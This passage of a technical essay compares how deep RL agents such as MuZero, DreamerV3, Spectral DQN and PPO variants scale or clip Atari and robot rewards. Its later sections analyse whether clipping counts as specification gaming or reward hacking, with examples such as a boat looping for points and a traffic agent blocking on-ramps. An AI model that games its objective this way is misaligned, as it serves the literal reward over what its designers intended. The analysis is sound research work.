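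If outcomes are random, the loss is smallest when each bin's probability equals its average weight in the targets. For the gamble between 1,000 points and nothing, these probabilities are 0.5 on bin 0, 0.18 on bin 31 and 0.32 on bin 32. MuZero averages the bins using these probabilities, which gives 15.82, and then converts the result to 273 points. R2D2 gives the same estimate, so the bins make learning more stable but still undervalue the gamble. Converting each bin to points before averaging would give 500, the gamble's true average.

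MuZero treats predicted rewards the same way. If the network assigns equal probability to a reward of 1,000 points and a reward of zero, the search uses a reward of 273 points rather than the mean of 500. The search adds up rewards and averages its simulations in points, but the network has already averaged the possible rewards on the compressed scale.

The bins also limit how large a value the network can express. The highest bin, 300, corresponds to about 58,700 points with ε = 0.001, but would correspond to only about 17,000 with ε = 0.01. MuZero averaged 1,674,767 points in Atlantis in games of up to 30 minutes. Spread evenly over 27,000 decisions, that is 62 points per decision, which gives a value of about 20,700 with MuZero's discount factor of 0.997. That value is within the limit for ε = 0.001 but above the limit for ε = 0.01.

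Later implementations differ on the constant ε. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses 601 bins in its Atari version of MuZero but sets ε to 0.01. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) uses Muesli, a related agent, with bins from −300 to 300 for both rewards and values.

MuZero also rescales values during its search. It chooses which action to simulate next by adding an exploration term to each action's value, and the size of this term would suit only some games if values stayed in points. The program therefore subtracts the lowest value found so far in the search and divides by the range, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. This keeps the order of the actions but can exaggerate small differences. If the search has found only values from 1,000 to 1,001 points, for example, those two values become 0 and 1.

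### Two versions of DreamerV3

DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model for training instead of searching before each move. It imagines short sequences of play, and an actor and a critic learn from them. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, designed it to learn Atari games, robot control, Minecraft and other tasks with the same settings. It needs no reward clipping. Instead of h, it uses a logarithm that also works for negative numbers:

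$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \operatorname{symexp}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\big(e^{|x|}-1\big)$$

The second function is the inverse of the first. Symlog turns 1,000 points into 6.91 and a million points into 13.8, so it compresses large scores far more than h does.

In the 2023 version of DreamerV3, the critic has 255 equally spaced bins from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale. It averages the bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and then applies symexp. MuZero also averages before inverting its transform. For an even chance of 1,000 points or nothing, the average is 3.45, which symexp converts to only 31 points, so the critic's estimate for this gamble is lower than for a certain 50 points.

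In the version published in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the bins are in points and run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), close together near zero and far apart at large values. The program also calculates the two-hot weights in points, then averages the bins without converting the result.

With 255 bins, the two nearest to 1,000 points are at about 872 and 1,021. For the gamble, a critic that has learned the correct probabilities gives 0.5 to the bin at 0, 0.07 to the bin at 872 and 0.43 to the bin at 1,021. The average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities, is 500 points, the ordinary mean. Averaging on the symlog scale with the same learned probabilities would again give 31.

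| Method | Order | Estimated value of an even chance of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 and Agent57 | Average compressed returns, then expand | 273 |
| MuZero | Average compressed bins, then expand | 273 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Average symlog bins, then expand | 31 |
| DreamerV3, 2025 | Expand the bins, then average | 500 |

The first three methods underestimate the average size of an uncertain loss, while the 2025 version of DreamerV3 again gives the ordinary mean.

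The 2023 version of DreamerV3 as a whole is less risk-averse than its critic. The actor learns from returns measured in points, and if an imagined sequence includes the outcome of the gamble, its return includes either the full 1,000 points or nothing. Averaged over many sequences, these returns push the actor toward the action with the higher mean. The critic's low estimate affects the return only where the critic's predictions are used, mainly for what happens after the roughly 15 imagined steps. The agent should therefore be close to risk-neutral about gambles that it resolves within about a second of play, and more risk-averse about later ones.

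Expanding the bins before averaging makes the estimated value sensitive to tiny errors in the probability of an extreme bin. The highest bin is at about 485 million points, so if the critic mistakenly gives it a probability of one in a million, the estimated value rises by 485 points. In the 2023 version, the same mistake would raise the average on the symlog scale by only 0.00002. Both versions set the critic's output weights to zero at the start of training to avoid large random predictions. All bins then have the same probability, and since they are symmetric around zero, the first predictions are 0.

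The order of averaging matters only when outcomes vary, and how they vary depends on the Atari setup. Agent57 played without sticky actions, a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. MuZero's tests varied the starting positions instead. In those experiments, most of the uncertainty came from what the screens don't show and from the agents' own random moves. DreamerV3 played with sticky actions, which add randomness to every game.

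### Normalizing returns for the actor

DreamerV3 changes the scale of returns a second time, in the actor's update. The actor receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a fixed weight of 0.0003 for all tasks. For this weight to suit both Pong and Atlantis, the returns must have a similar size. The program divides the actor's error, the return minus the critic's estimate, by

$$\max(1, S), \qquad S = \text{running average of } (P_{95} - P_{5})$$

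where P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a training batch. The running average keeps 99% of its old value at each update.

Within a game, this scaling only changes how much points count relative to the bonus for randomness, as with Pop-Art in IMPALA. Hafner and colleagues based the scale on percentiles because a few unusually lucky episodes would otherwise determine it and shrink all other returns too much.

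The lower limit of 1 keeps the program from enlarging small returns. When the agent has hardly scored in a game, differences between returns come mostly from errors in the network's predictions. Suppose the estimated values of two actions differ by 0.0001 only because of such an error, and the choice has no later consequences. If the returns are not rescaled, the actor's best policy picks the action with the higher estimate 58% of the time. If the program stretched the difference to 1, the actor would pick that action almost always and stop exploring.

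The limit also means that DreamerV3 depends partly on reward scale. If a designer divides all rewards in a game by a million, S stays below 1, and the bonus for randomness outweighs the rewards. While S stays above 1, multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change this balance.

Hafner and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on 14 tasks. The changes to how the world model learns mattered most, followed by return normalization and then the exponentially spaced bins. Each part was critical for some tasks and made little difference in others. They didn't compare the two orders of averaging in these tests, so the results can't show whether the ordinary mean led to better play.

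### Scores before 2025

The next table compares these agents with Ape-X DQN, which trained on clipped rewards. All the scores are from 2020 or earlier.

| Game | Human | Ape-X DQN | R2D2 | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 161 | 18 | 220 | 260 | 251 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 11,255 | 42,282 | 243,401 | 63,994 |
| Time Pilot | 5,229 | 87,085 | 445,377 | 476,764 | 405,425 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −10,790 | −30,022 | −29,968 | −4,203 |

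The Bowling scores fit the expectation that clipping hides the value of a strike. In Time Pilot, the first unclipped Pop-Art agent had done worse than its clipped counterpart, but the three later agents scored several times as much as Ape-X DQN. These agents also differed from Ape-X DQN in memory, planning, exploration or discount factor, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

In Skiing, R2D2 and MuZero scored well below the random-play average of −17,098, probably because of their discount factor. The penalty for missing gates comes only at the end of the run. With γ = 0.997, a penalty one minute away keeps 7% of its weight, so an agent that has missed gates can raise its return by delaying the finish. With γ = 0.9999, the penalty keeps 91%, but using this value for every game made R2D2 very unstable. Agent57's controller soon selected a high discount factor in Skiing, and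 the agent passed the human score after 78 billion frames.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. MuZero had higher mean and median scores but failed completely in several games, including Venture. DreamerV3 later outperformed MuZero on the same games with a budget of 200 million frames and much less computation.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both approaches, and the choice mostly depends on the type of agent. Agents descended from DreamerV3 learn from unclipped rewards and normalize returns. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, gives some imagined returns less weight or none. Two of its three modes also exclude zero-weight returns from the normalization statistics. Excluding them can change S, and therefore how the agent balances scoring points against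 acting randomly, even though the rewards stay the same.

Simpler agents often still clip rewards. Optimistic Policy Regularization does so, as does the default Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3. Clipping remains the default partly because people tuned the usual DQN and PPO settings on clipped rewards. Another reason to keep it is that PPO performed much worse on raw rewards in tests by Sullivan and colleagues.

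A researcher can also combine both transformations by accident, by adding MuZero's bins to an agent whose wrapper clips rewards by default. Training would run without an error message, but the agent would be maximizing the discounted number of scoring steps. The mistake would be visible in the predicted values. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.997, no return can exceed 333, which h maps to 17.6, so only the first 18 of the 300 positive bins would be used.

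## Large and small rewards within one game

Multiplying every reward in a game by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it doesn't change the ratio between the game's large and small rewards either. If that ratio is extreme, a neural network may learn the high-scoring part of the game at the expense of the rest.

Suppose an early state is worth 1 point and a late one 10,000 points. The network's estimate is off by 10% for the early state and by 1% for the late one, so the errors are 0.1 and 100 points. The late state then adds a million times as much to a squared loss, even though its estimate is more accurate in relative terms. Updates therefore mostly correct the late estimate, and they can make the early one worse because both depend on the same weights.

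Dividing all rewards by 1,000 shrinks both errors, but one loss is still a million times the other. Pop-Art can't change this ratio either, because it divides all of a game's targets by one scale σ. Value rescaling with ε = 0.01 reduces it to about 1,700.

Giving priority to large values often makes sense, since mistakes there lose more points. It is counterproductive when the agent must first play well for small rewards to reach the large ones. Dann and Thangarajah call a task progressive if its rewards tend to grow over time. In Video Pinball, for example, the player can build up a multiplier that raises the score for each bumper hit.

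### Ponglantis and Exponential Pong

Dann and Thangarajah built two games to study extreme cases. One of them, Ponglantis, starts as Pong, with a reward of 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. Once the player has scored 10 points, the game switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times as large. Ponglantis ends when the player loses a life in Atlantis.

Exponential Pong multiplies each reward by 2ⁿ, where n is the player's current score. The first point is worth 1, the second 2 and the twenty-first 1,048,576, and the penalty for conceding a point grows at the same rate. Winning every point gives the highest possible total in both Exponential Pong and ordinary Pong, so a perfect Pong player would not need to learn anything new.

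A Pop-Art agent and a version of DQN with value rescaling were each trained five times on the raw rewards. In Ponglantis, the Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase, probably because the first large targets from Atlantis raised σ. If σ is 1,000, a point in Pong becomes 0.001 after normalization and barely affects the network. The agent with value rescaling eventually made some progress in Atlantis. Both agents essentially failed in Exponential Pong.

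The prediction errors in Exponential Pong suggest how the agent with value rescaling got stuck. Its errors stayed near 5% of the target for states where it had few points, but it never learned accurate values for states where it had more than about seven. When it reached high scores, the large targets disturbed its estimates for the start of the game. It then played the start worse and reached high scores too rarely to learn about them. Pop-Art's errors were less stable and began to spike as soon as the agent reached moderate scores.

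The next experiments divided the agents' rewards in Atlantis by 10 or 100 to find how large a jump each method could handle.

| Approximate jump in reward size | Pop-Art | Value rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | Stalls in Pong | Some progress in Atlantis |
| 100 times | Still does poorly | Does much better |
| 10 times | Learns reliably | Does much better |

Dann and Thangarajah also reversed the order, so that Atlantis came first and Pong followed after the agent lost a life. All the agents then improved steadily, which supports the view that the order of the rewards matters as well as their range. The test doesn't show whether the agents learned both phases, because a few points in Pong are too few to notice in a total of many thousands. The agent with value rescaling still did worse than in the mildest version of Ponglantis, even though it no longer had to play Pong well to reach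 Atlantis, so the size of the Atlantis rewards seems to be a separate problem for it.

Neither experiment includes an agent trained on clipped rewards, which would have been a useful comparison. Clipping turns Exponential Pong back into ordinary Pong, where DQN averaged 20 points in 2013, so an agent trained this way would probably have solved the game easily. But clipping doesn't work well in every game, as Bowling shows.

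### Splitting a reward into bounded parts

Dann and Thangarajah wanted to keep the full size of each reward without giving large rewards most of the influence on the network. Their method, Spectral DQN, splits every reward into several components between −1 and 1. It divides the number line into buckets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fills them in order.

For a reward of 6.5, the first two buckets take 1 and 2 points and are full. The remaining 3.5 points fill 87.5% of the third bucket, whose width is 4. The components are therefore (1, 1, 0.875, 0, 0, …), and multiplying each by its bucket's width restores the reward:

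$$1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.875 = 6.5$$

With buckets of width 2ⁱ, numbered from i = 0, the formula for component i of a reward r is

$$r_i = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|r| - (2^i - 1)}{2^i}\right)\right)$$

where 2ⁱ − 1 is the total width of the earlier buckets. A reward of 1 activates one component. A reward of 1,000 fills nine buckets and 95.5% of a tenth. If a new network predicts 0 for every component and the loss weights them equally, the larger reward adds about 10 times as much to the loss as the smaller one, compared with a million times as much for an ordinary squared loss.

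Ordinary binary digits would also split a reward into bounded parts, but a small change in the reward can flip many digits at once. For example, 63 is 0111111 in binary and 64 is 1000000, so a reward of 63 would activate six components and a reward of 64 only one. With buckets, a small change in the reward causes only a small change in its components.

The network learns a separate action value Qᵢ for each component and adds them up to choose an action:

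$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} 2^i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

With N = 20, there are 21 outputs for each action, enough for rewards of up to about two million points. As with clipped rewards, no component's return can exceed 100 when γ = 0.99.

Like clipping, the split acts on each reward separately, but the weighted sum of the components recovers the whole reward, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The values also remain correct when outcomes are random, because averaging and weighted addition can happen in either order. For an even chance of 1,000 points or nothing, the ten active components each average half their full value, and their weighted sum is 500, whereas R2D2's compressed values would give 273.

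Dann and Thangarajah prove that the method behaves exactly like ordinary Q-learning when values are stored in a table and no reward exceeds the total width of the buckets. The proof requires every component's target to use the same next action, the one with the highest total value. If each component used its own best action, the components could add up to a return that no single policy can earn. However, the paper's loss formula for the neural network takes a separate maximum for each component, though this may be shorthand.

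### Balancing the components

The split brings little benefit if the large components then get most of the weight in the loss. An agent trained with component i weighted by 2ⁱ, its weight in the total value, did worse in both artificial games than DQN with value rescaling.

Even with equal weights, the lower components would dominate the lower layers of the network, because small rewards usually come more often and give those components larger returns. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already pointed out that normalizing each output separately can stop its natural size from determining its importance in the loss. Spectral DQN divides each component's error signal to the lower layers by the variance of that component's targets and leaves the last layer's updates unchanged. Without this correction, performance collapsed in four of six standard Atari games.

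The large weights in the sum also magnify small errors. An error of 0.001 in the highest component changes the total value by more than 1,000 points. The program therefore initializes the last layer's weights to zero, so that components the game never uses add no random noise.

With these corrections, Spectral DQN scored much higher than the other agents in Ponglantis and eventually beat the computer player comfortably in Exponential Pong. Its play improved suddenly after about 25 million frames, around the time its prediction errors fell below 5%. Whenever it reached a new high score, it quickly learned values for new states, and its errors for earlier states stayed stable.

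The six standard games were a fairer test because Dann and Thangarajah hadn't designed them to favor the method. On average over five runs, Spectral DQN clearly beat both Pop-Art and value rescaling in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball. It lost to value rescaling in Centipede and roughly matched or beat both methods in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby.

Progressive rewards can't explain all of these gains. None of the six games has a reward jump as large as the hundredfold one that value rescaling could handle, and rewards in Bowling don't grow much over time. The bounded targets may be easier to learn. Extra weight on small rewards may also help the network detect useful events. In Video Pinball, for example, a spinner gives only one point per hit but can greatly change the ball's speed.

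The same overlap between large and small rewards could explain the loss in Centipede. Every large reward also activates the low components, so the network may learn to predict large rewards wherever small ones occur. Losing a life in Centipede triggers a stream of small rewards, so the network could overestimate the value of dying.

### Return-based scaling

Spectral DQN gives large and small rewards separate outputs. The return-based scaling of Schaul and colleagues instead divides all TD errors for one output by a single number σ, where

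$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}[R] + \operatorname{Var}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

Here R is the reward at a step and G is the return from that step. The discount factor γ varies because the program sets it to zero on the last step of each episode. If γ is close to 1 on all other steps and episodes last T steps on average, Var[γ] is about 1/T.

The formula estimates how much TD errors vary early in learning. To derive it, Schaul and colleagues write the error as

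$$R + \gamma\,(V' - V) - (1-\gamma)\,V$$

where V and V′ are the estimated values of the current and next states. They treat the three terms as independent, replace the unknown values with observed returns, and drop the terms that matter little. The independence assumption is plausible only at the start, before the network has learned to predict rewards.

Simpler scales fail in some cases. For example, in an undiscounted 100-step episode with a reward of −1 per step, the returns run from −100 to −1. Putting those returns in random order would change the rewards needed to produce them, but the set of returns would stay the same.

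| | Constant penalty | Same returns in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0 | About 41 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Return-based σ | 5.8 | About 42 |

Rewards can't be divided by their spread under the constant penalty because that spread is zero, although the network still has to learn values as low as −100. The spread of rewards also ignores the discount factor. Dividing by the spread of returns, as Pop-Art does, treats both sequences alike, while the return-based scale distinguishes them.

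Dividing TD errors by their own recent spread can amplify noise. As predictions improve, the errors shrink and so does the divisor, which magnifies whatever error remains. In a small regression test by Schaul and colleagues, this repeatedly made the error jump a thousandfold, and the weights never settled. Rewards and returns don't shrink as predictions improve, so a divisor based on them doesn't shrink in this way.

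Return-based scaling did not meaningfully change the overall scores of the R2D2-based agent with one head, probably because the agent's optimizer, Adam, already rescales each weight's updates. When the researchers replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the agent played almost at random at every learning rate they tried.

The ten-headed agent, by contrast, improved greatly on every summary measure. Adam can't balance the heads because it rescales their combined gradient in the shared layers, leaving the proportions of their contributions unchanged. Separate values of σ change those proportions. Predictions became more accurate for all ten heads, especially those with low discount factors. Pop-Art also helped the ten-headed agent, but with a far lower median score.

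Return-based scaling wouldn't solve the problem in Ponglantis by itself. A single head would divide its errors from Pong and Atlantis by the same σ, so their ratio wouldn't change. The ten-headed agent could avoid the problem by following a head trained on clipped rewards.

### A score reset and a constant penalty

The ten-headed agent's performance in Asterix collapsed repeatedly when it used Pop-Art. Schaul and colleagues think this happened because Pop-Art bases its scale on recent data, so one extreme target, such as the reward of −1,000,000 when the score counter resets, changes the scale sharply.

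Their settings may have made this worse. They capped Pop-Art's σ at 1,000, so a target of −1,000,000 was still about −1,000 after normalization. Without that cap, the normalized target would have been about −32 at their update rate of β = 0.001.

Learning in Asterix remained stable with return-based scaling, which calculates σ from all the data seen so far. For batches with unusually large rewards, the program also calculates σ from the batch alone and uses the larger value. A single reward of −1,000,000 in a batch of 32 sequences of 80 steps gives a σ of about 20,000, which reduces an error of a million to about 50.

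In Skiing, the constant penalties put all values far below a new network's first predictions. The network must lower its predictions that far before it can learn the smaller differences in value that depend on skill. With γ = 0.997, for example, a penalty of 5 points at every decision adds up to a value of about −1,667 when the end of the run is far away.

Scaling errors doesn't remove this distance, because the network still predicts values in points. At the learning rate Schaul and colleagues used, Adam typically changes a weight by at most about 0.0002 per update. The last layer's bias, which shifts all predictions equally, could move by only about 20 in 100,000 updates, or 500 million frames. Many other weights must supply the rest. This may be why average predictions took about that long to become accurate, and why starting the bias near the average return helped so much. The researchers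 expect that starting point to matter little in most other Atari games.

### Running reward scaling in PPO

Many programs for PPO scale rewards before the algorithm uses them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe the version in OpenAI Baselines. The program keeps a discounted sum of past rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of all the values this sum has taken:

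$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\operatorname{std}(S)},\ -10,\ 10\right)$$

The program divides each reward by a standard deviation but doesn't subtract a mean, which would add a constant offset that can make an agent prefer longer or shorter episodes. The division keeps the ranking of policies as long as the standard deviation stays the same. Clipping the scaled rewards, usually to between −10 and 10 but sometimes to between −5 and 5, can still change that ranking.

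Suppose each step has a 10% chance of giving 1 point and a smaller chance of giving 100 points. If γ = 0.99 and the rewards are independent, the scaled rewards are as follows.

| How often 100 points come | Small reward | Large reward before clipping | Large reward after clipping | Ratio of large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 0.04 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 100 |
| Every 10,000 steps | 0.14 | 13.5 | 10 | 74 |
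| Every 100,000 steps | 0.32 | 32.4 | 10 | 31 |

A rarer large reward raises the standard deviation less, so clipping reduces that reward more. This clipping distorts rewards far less than DQN's limits of −1 and 1, which would always make the large and small rewards equal. But it most strongly affects the rewards that an agent has only begun to find.

Engstrom and colleagues tested reward scaling and three other PPO implementation details in all 16 combinations. They used two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, with five runs per combination and separately tuned learning rates. Reward scaling had a significant effect and was necessary for the best results. They lacked the computing power to test reward clipping in the same way. When they tuned a PPO variant, the best clipping limit they found was 2.5 for one robot, 10 for another and 30 for a third.

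The running calculation may be unnecessary. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, and that dividing by a fixed constant worked just as well. Scaling may help because a new critic predicts values near zero, so unscaled rewards outweigh its predictions when the program calculates the actor's errors. A fixed constant is easier to choose for these robots than for Atari games, where scores can grow by orders of magnitude during training.

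*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found that normalizing the critic's targets had different effects in different environments. It was crucial for Humanoid and HalfCheetah, helped slightly for Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt Walker2d. Normalizing the actor's errors within each batch made little difference.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) found no clear evidence that clipping helps after rewards have been scaled. The same PPO program uses only the sign of each reward for Atari, so results for running reward scaling on robots don't carry over directly to PPO on Atari. Methods for handling large scores can also hurt performance where returns already have a convenient range. Sullivan and colleagues found that PPO with DreamerV3's techniques did worse than ordinary PPO on control tasks whose returns lie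 between 0 and 1,000.

### Reward scale in recent agents

Sensitivity to reward scale remains a practical problem in 2026, including for agents based on DreamerV3. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent on six Atari games in sequence, while continuing to train it on stored experience from earlier games. Games with high returns dominated the updates, and learning suffered in the others. The researchers therefore multiplied each game's rewards by a fixed number, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing.

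These factors don't change the optimal policy within any game, and the agent doesn't need to know which game it is playing. But the researchers first had to train separate agents on each game to find suitable values. They also tried an automatic non-linear adjustment of the actor's errors, which hurt performance on single games.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) uses bins like MuZero's, instead of normalizing rewards, for an agent that learns many robot control tasks.

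A learning rule can also adapt to the reward scale. Luo tested Disco103, a rule found by automated search that keeps a memory of earlier updates. In Catch, an agent trained with it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 at every tested reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the agent reached that score only at scales from 1 to 1,000. The memory helped with very small rewards, where Pop-Art had made no difference. In a simplified version of Breakout, the agent handled all five tested scales even without the memory.

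*K-Score* (2026) criticizes running means and standard deviations as heuristics that can fail when rewards change during training. It replaces them with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements and calculates the uncertainty of each estimate.

Normalization can remove useful information. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), the reward is a learned measure of how much influence an agent has over its surroundings. Normalizing this reward made little difference in continuous control tasks, but normalizing it throughout training significantly hurt learning in the survival game Craftax-Classic.

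*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models. The training program scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the mean score from each, and often divides by the standard deviation of the scores. After the division, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, so a trivial difference in quality counts as much as a large one. In a diagnostic run, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without the division.

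## The designed reward and the game's own score

When an agent trained on clipped rewards ignores the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, it is playing for its training reward, so its learning has not failed. DQN's designers knowingly created the mismatch between that reward and the game score to make learning stable. Behavior that exploits a flaw in an objective is usually called specification gaming, but whether the term covers this case depends on the definition.

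### Clipping and specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) mentions a tic-tac-toe program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

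Rudner and Toner also describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin hid trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. The handler's reward had the same flaw as a clipped reward, because a scrap earned as much as a large piece.

An agent trained on clipped rewards fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition because it maximizes its literal objective, the number of scoring steps, but misses the intended outcome, a high score. The definition applies whether or not the designers anticipated the problem. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute such behavior to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and clipping likewise misspecifies the task.

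The main argument against the label is that the designers knew about the mismatch. Hessel and colleagues state that clipping changes the agent's objective, and that it can work if the new objective is close enough to the old one. The designers accepted a known error in exchange for stable learning, which is an engineering compromise rather than a loophole they overlooked. Rudner and Toner also describe gaming more narrowly, as techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted", whereas eating pellets is part of playing Ms. Pac-Man well.

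The designers warned in 2013 that clipping could hurt performance, but they did not identify which games would suffer or how. Nobody could have predicted from their warning that agents would avoid strikes in Bowling.

Krakovna and colleagues add that loopholes are unimportant when researchers use Atari only to compare learning algorithms. On this view, finding a strange way to reach the objective is even a good sign. This reasoning applies to an agent that raises its game score by odd means, but not to the Ms. Pac-Man agent trained on clipped rewards, whose game score is lower than it could be.

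Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition of reward hacking that compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human behavior. A proxy is a reward that designers use in place of the true one. Their definition has two conditions:

- The proxy and the true reward are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- A policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

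In one example, a traffic simulation has a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

If each action in each state gives a fixed reward, clipping always meets the first condition, provided the base policy's clipped rewards are not all the same. Clipping never reverses the order of two rewards, so the raw and clipped rewards must be positively correlated. For example, if the base policy earns 10 points on 10% of steps, 1,000 points on 1%, and nothing on the rest, the correlation is 0.31.

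The second condition depends on the base policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent that van Hasselt and colleagues trained with clipped rewards scored more than random play but less than the human. If the game score is the true return, this is reward hacking relative to the human but not relative to random play. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this kind of threshold partly to avoid counting every mediocre result as hacking.

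The broad definition therefore includes clipping, and the narrower ones include it only in some games or comparisons. The label doesn't indicate that the designers of a clipped agent know about the mismatch in advance. Because they have both rewards, they can compare them to look for the games in which the mismatch matters.

### When a clipped reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a stricter test for such a comparison. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

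$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. A single pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders is enough. Ties do not count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, describes it as less strict than this one.

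Skalse and colleagues illustrate the test with a cleaning robot. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the robot receives 1 for each room. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean, the two rewards are unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the rewards become hackable, because the robot receives more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone (2 versus 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 versus 2.5). Clipping would produce this proxy, since 1, 1.5 and 3 all become 1.

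The next table applies the test to three policies in Ms. Pac-Man, ignoring discounting and the points for the pellets that make ghosts edible.

| Policy | Raw return | Clipped return |
|---|---|---|
| Eat 20 pellets | 200 | 20 |
| Eat 40 pellets | 400 | 40 |
| Eat 4 ghosts and 5 pellets | 3,050 | 9 |

Both rewards rank 40 pellets above 20, so the set of just the two pellet policies is unhackable. Adding the ghost policy makes the set hackable, because that policy has the highest raw return and the lowest clipped return. A researcher who compared the two returns early in training, before any agent had learned to catch ghosts, would find no conflict.

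Clipping can also create ties without reversing the order of any pair, as it does in the one-throw version of Bowling among throws that are certain to hit at least one pin. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it only replaces differences with ties, so a simplification never rewards the agent for playing worse.

The test is much harder to pass when policies can act randomly. In the version where the kitchen is worth 2, cleaning the kitchen for certain has a higher expected true reward than a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and bedroom and otherwise doing nothing (2 versus 1.5), but a lower expected proxy reward (1 versus 1.2). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them rates all policies equally. The same restriction applies when only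 nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

Clipped and raw rewards therefore form a hackable pair in any game where clipping changes the full ranking of policies, which probably includes most Atari games with rewards of different sizes. We can infer little from this about how a particular agent will play. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, since the agent may never come across the policies whose ranking reverses under clipping.

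They also worry less about a good policy with a low proxy reward than about a bad policy with a high one, because an agent optimizing the proxy is unlikely to discover the good policy. Most of the known harm from clipping in Atari is the milder kind, where the agent misses a better strategy. A game with large penalties would be an exception, because clipping hides their size.

Early results can still be misleading if the agent quickly finds a simple policy that scores well. The raw score rises with the training reward at first, then falls as the agent gets better at earning that reward. Saving the network with the best raw score, as the original DQN program does, limits this damage.

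### Three places where play can go wrong

Rudner and Toner distinguish what designers want a system to do, the objective they give it, and what it does. In Atari games, the score is a further element between what people want and the reward the learning algorithm receives. A disappointing agent can therefore result from a gap between what people want and the score, between the score and the reward, or between the reward and the agent's behavior.

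- **Between the game score and what players value.** Points may not reflect good play, as with the score counter that resets in Asterix.
- **Between the training reward and the game score.** Clipping belongs here, along with discounting and the rule that a lost life ends a training episode.
- **Between learned behavior and the training reward.** The agent may explore too little, learn unstably or estimate values badly. The Pop-Art agent that scored below random play in Star Gunner is probably a case of this.

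The boat-racing game Coast Runners shows why it helps to distinguish the designed reward from the game's own score. An agent drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same green blocks, instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward for the blocks as shaping that changed the optimal policy, while Rudner and Toner write that looping was the best way to earn points. If the game itself awards those points, the agent did well by the game's score, and the fault lies in using that score as a measure of winning the race. If the designers had added the reward, the fault would lie in the training reward. In either case, a better learning algorithm would not have made the boat finish the race.

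In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, better learning did help. Rainbow-IQN scored far higher than Double DQN when both trained on the same clipped rewards.

Value rescaling is harder to classify because it depends on what the objective is. If the compressed equation defines a new objective, as van Hasselt and colleagues argue, the resulting risk aversion is a difference between the training reward and the game score. If the objective is still the discounted return, the risk aversion is an error in the learned values.

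### Discounting and lost lives

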